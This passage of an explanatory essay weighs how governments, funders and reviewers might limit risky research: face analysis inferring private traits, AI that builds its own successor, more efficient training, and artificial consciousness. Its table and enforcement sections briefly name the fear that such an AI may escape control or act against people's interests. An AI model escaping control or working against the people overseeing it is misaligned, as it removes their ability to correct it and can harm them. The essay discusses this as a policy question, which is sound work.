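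A ban could fairly clearly define the forbidden research as training software to infer from a face something that a person may want to hide, such as sexual orientation or religion. It would have to exempt health, because doctors use software that suggests rare genetic disorders from a patient's facial features. Editors could spot a breach in a submitted paper, but nobody could reliably detect one by a person working privately with a laptop and labelled photographs.

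Existing research rules mostly address other concerns, and none of those described here bans the subject. Under American regulations, university ethics boards should weigh the risks to the people in a study, but not the long-range effects of applying its findings. Stanford's board approved the work. Journals and conferences have since gone further. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist, and its reviewers can send a paper for a separate ethics review. In 2022 the journal Nature Human Behaviour said it might change or refuse papers that undermined the dignity or rights of a group of people.

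Kou and colleagues think machine-learning researchers are still not held accountable for what they claim about society. They say papers usually support such claims only with accuracy scores, and that the sexual orientation study relied on reductive assumptions about sex, gender and sexuality. They want researchers to state and defend such claims. One advantage of this approach is that reviewers are better qualified to judge evidence than to predict what governments will do with it. But it would not stop an accurate, well-argued study, which might be the most dangerous kind.

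The European Union regulated the product instead. Since February 2025, its AI Act has forbidden the sale or use of systems that sort people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Baltimore could have accepted this division, since he thought society should restrain technologies and leave research alone.

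The best reply is that a published method is also available to governments outside Europe. Kitcher's argument about harmful inquiry applies as well, since a better classifier of sexual orientation could harm gay people much more than it helps them. But Wang and Kosinski used ordinary tools, so a ban on papers like theirs would probably not have kept the method from a government that wanted it.

### Where the danger lies

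The proposals differ on where the danger arises, which affects how early anyone has to intervene. The table is based on the fears behind each proposal, without assessing whether they are justified.

| Line of research | Danger in the experiment | Danger in the product | Danger in the published knowledge | Moral objection to the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that develops its own successor | High: people may lose control during the research | High: the successor may act against people's interests | Moderate: others may copy the method | Slight |
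| More efficient training and chips | Low while experiments are small | High: it may lead to superintelligence | High: it weakens every limit on computing | None |
| Artificial consciousness | High: the test system may suffer | High: a company may sell many copies that suffer | Moderate: someone may use it to cause suffering | Strong: nobody should create a being likely to suffer |
| Private traits from faces | Low, apart from the use of photographs without consent | High: police or employers may persecute people | Moderate: it shows that the method can work | Strong: it pries into what people keep private |

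If the danger is mainly in the product, a government can allow the research and ban the product's sale, as the European Union did with face analysis. A sales ban would come too late to protect a conscious machine that suffers in the laboratory, or to stop an AI that escapes control before anyone sells it. Research on more efficient training becomes dangerous when other people learn the method, so a government would have to stop the research or its publication.

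### Differential technology development

A funder can try to have protective work finished before dangerous work, instead of banning the dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this approach, called differential technology development, in 2002. Funders can use grants, staff and exemptions as well as delays, so they only have to recognise some projects as useful, not describe everything dangerous. A funder who wrongly favours a project wastes a grant, which is less harmful than a mistaken government ban that may prevent a discovery.

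In his work on artificial consciousness, the neuroscientist Hoel proposes that engineers build "qualiaphobic" networks, which could be conscious under as few theories of consciousness as possible. Engineers could make a network more like a lookup table, which only matches each input to a stored answer, break up the unity that conscious experience seems to have, or design the network to fail the requirements of the most popular theories. They would not need to know which theory is true. Hoel expects that companies that would never admit their models might be conscious would still adopt such designs as a precaution.

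The plan depends on the safer designs working about as well as the others. Metzinger discusses a similar idea, a machine that recognises its bad states as representations and so doesn't suffer from them, but two researchers he cites warn that it would need more computing. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that engineers can keep the useful function of pain without the suffering. Metzinger also fears that suffering will become commercially attractive if it makes machines learn faster. Companies would then have a reason to avoid the safer design, and grants favouring it might not be enough.

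The main difficulty with this approach in AI, which Ball raised, is that safety research can also make models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method of training AI on human preferences. People compare a system's attempts at a task, and training makes the system behave more like the attempts they preferred. The method was meant to get AI to do what people want even when they can't write down a precise goal. OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between companies.

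A safety project shortens the time people are exposed to a dangerous capability only if it brings the protection forward by more than it brings the capability forward. Suppose the capability will arrive in 60 months and the protection in 84, leaving people exposed for 24 months. A safety project brings the protection forward by 12 months. If it also brings the capability forward by 6 months, people are exposed for 18 months. If it brings the capability forward by 15 months, they are exposed for 27, which is longer than without the project. A funder would have to estimate both effects before the work began, and Baltimore's examples of unplanned discoveries are good evidence that such estimates will often be wrong.

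Scher and colleagues also doubt that protection can always catch up. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack computer systems that nobody has yet secured. This is a good argument against relying on protective research alone, but not against doing it. A government could fund such research with or without a ban.

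### Who could enforce a boundary

Baltimore's claim that nobody could devise controls on research is wrong in the case of face analysis. European legislators described the uses they wanted to forbid, and left oversight of the research to universities, editors and conference reviewers. Reviewers can recognise a face-analysis study, but they have no power over anyone who doesn't want to publish.

A limit on AI that develops its own successor seems workable inside a company that admits inspectors. For now, companies mostly set that limit themselves by deciding how much of their research to hand over to AI. They have a commercial reason to hand over more, so Ball is right to want a law.

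Researchers have proposed rules on artificial consciousness, and funders could enforce them, but only against people who deliberately try to build a conscious machine. No legislature could write a useful rule against creating one by accident while experts disagree so widely about what would count as conscious.

Baltimore is closest to being right about research on more efficient training. Governments could control chips, but controlling this research would be harder. MIRI's draft treaty defines forbidden research by its effect on what AI can do, which researchers may not know until they have finished, and they could do much of the work on equipment that the treaty lets anyone own. No government has adopted the treaty. A government that tried to enforce it would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and Scher warns that officials could use the same powers for political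 repression or to suppress legitimate research.
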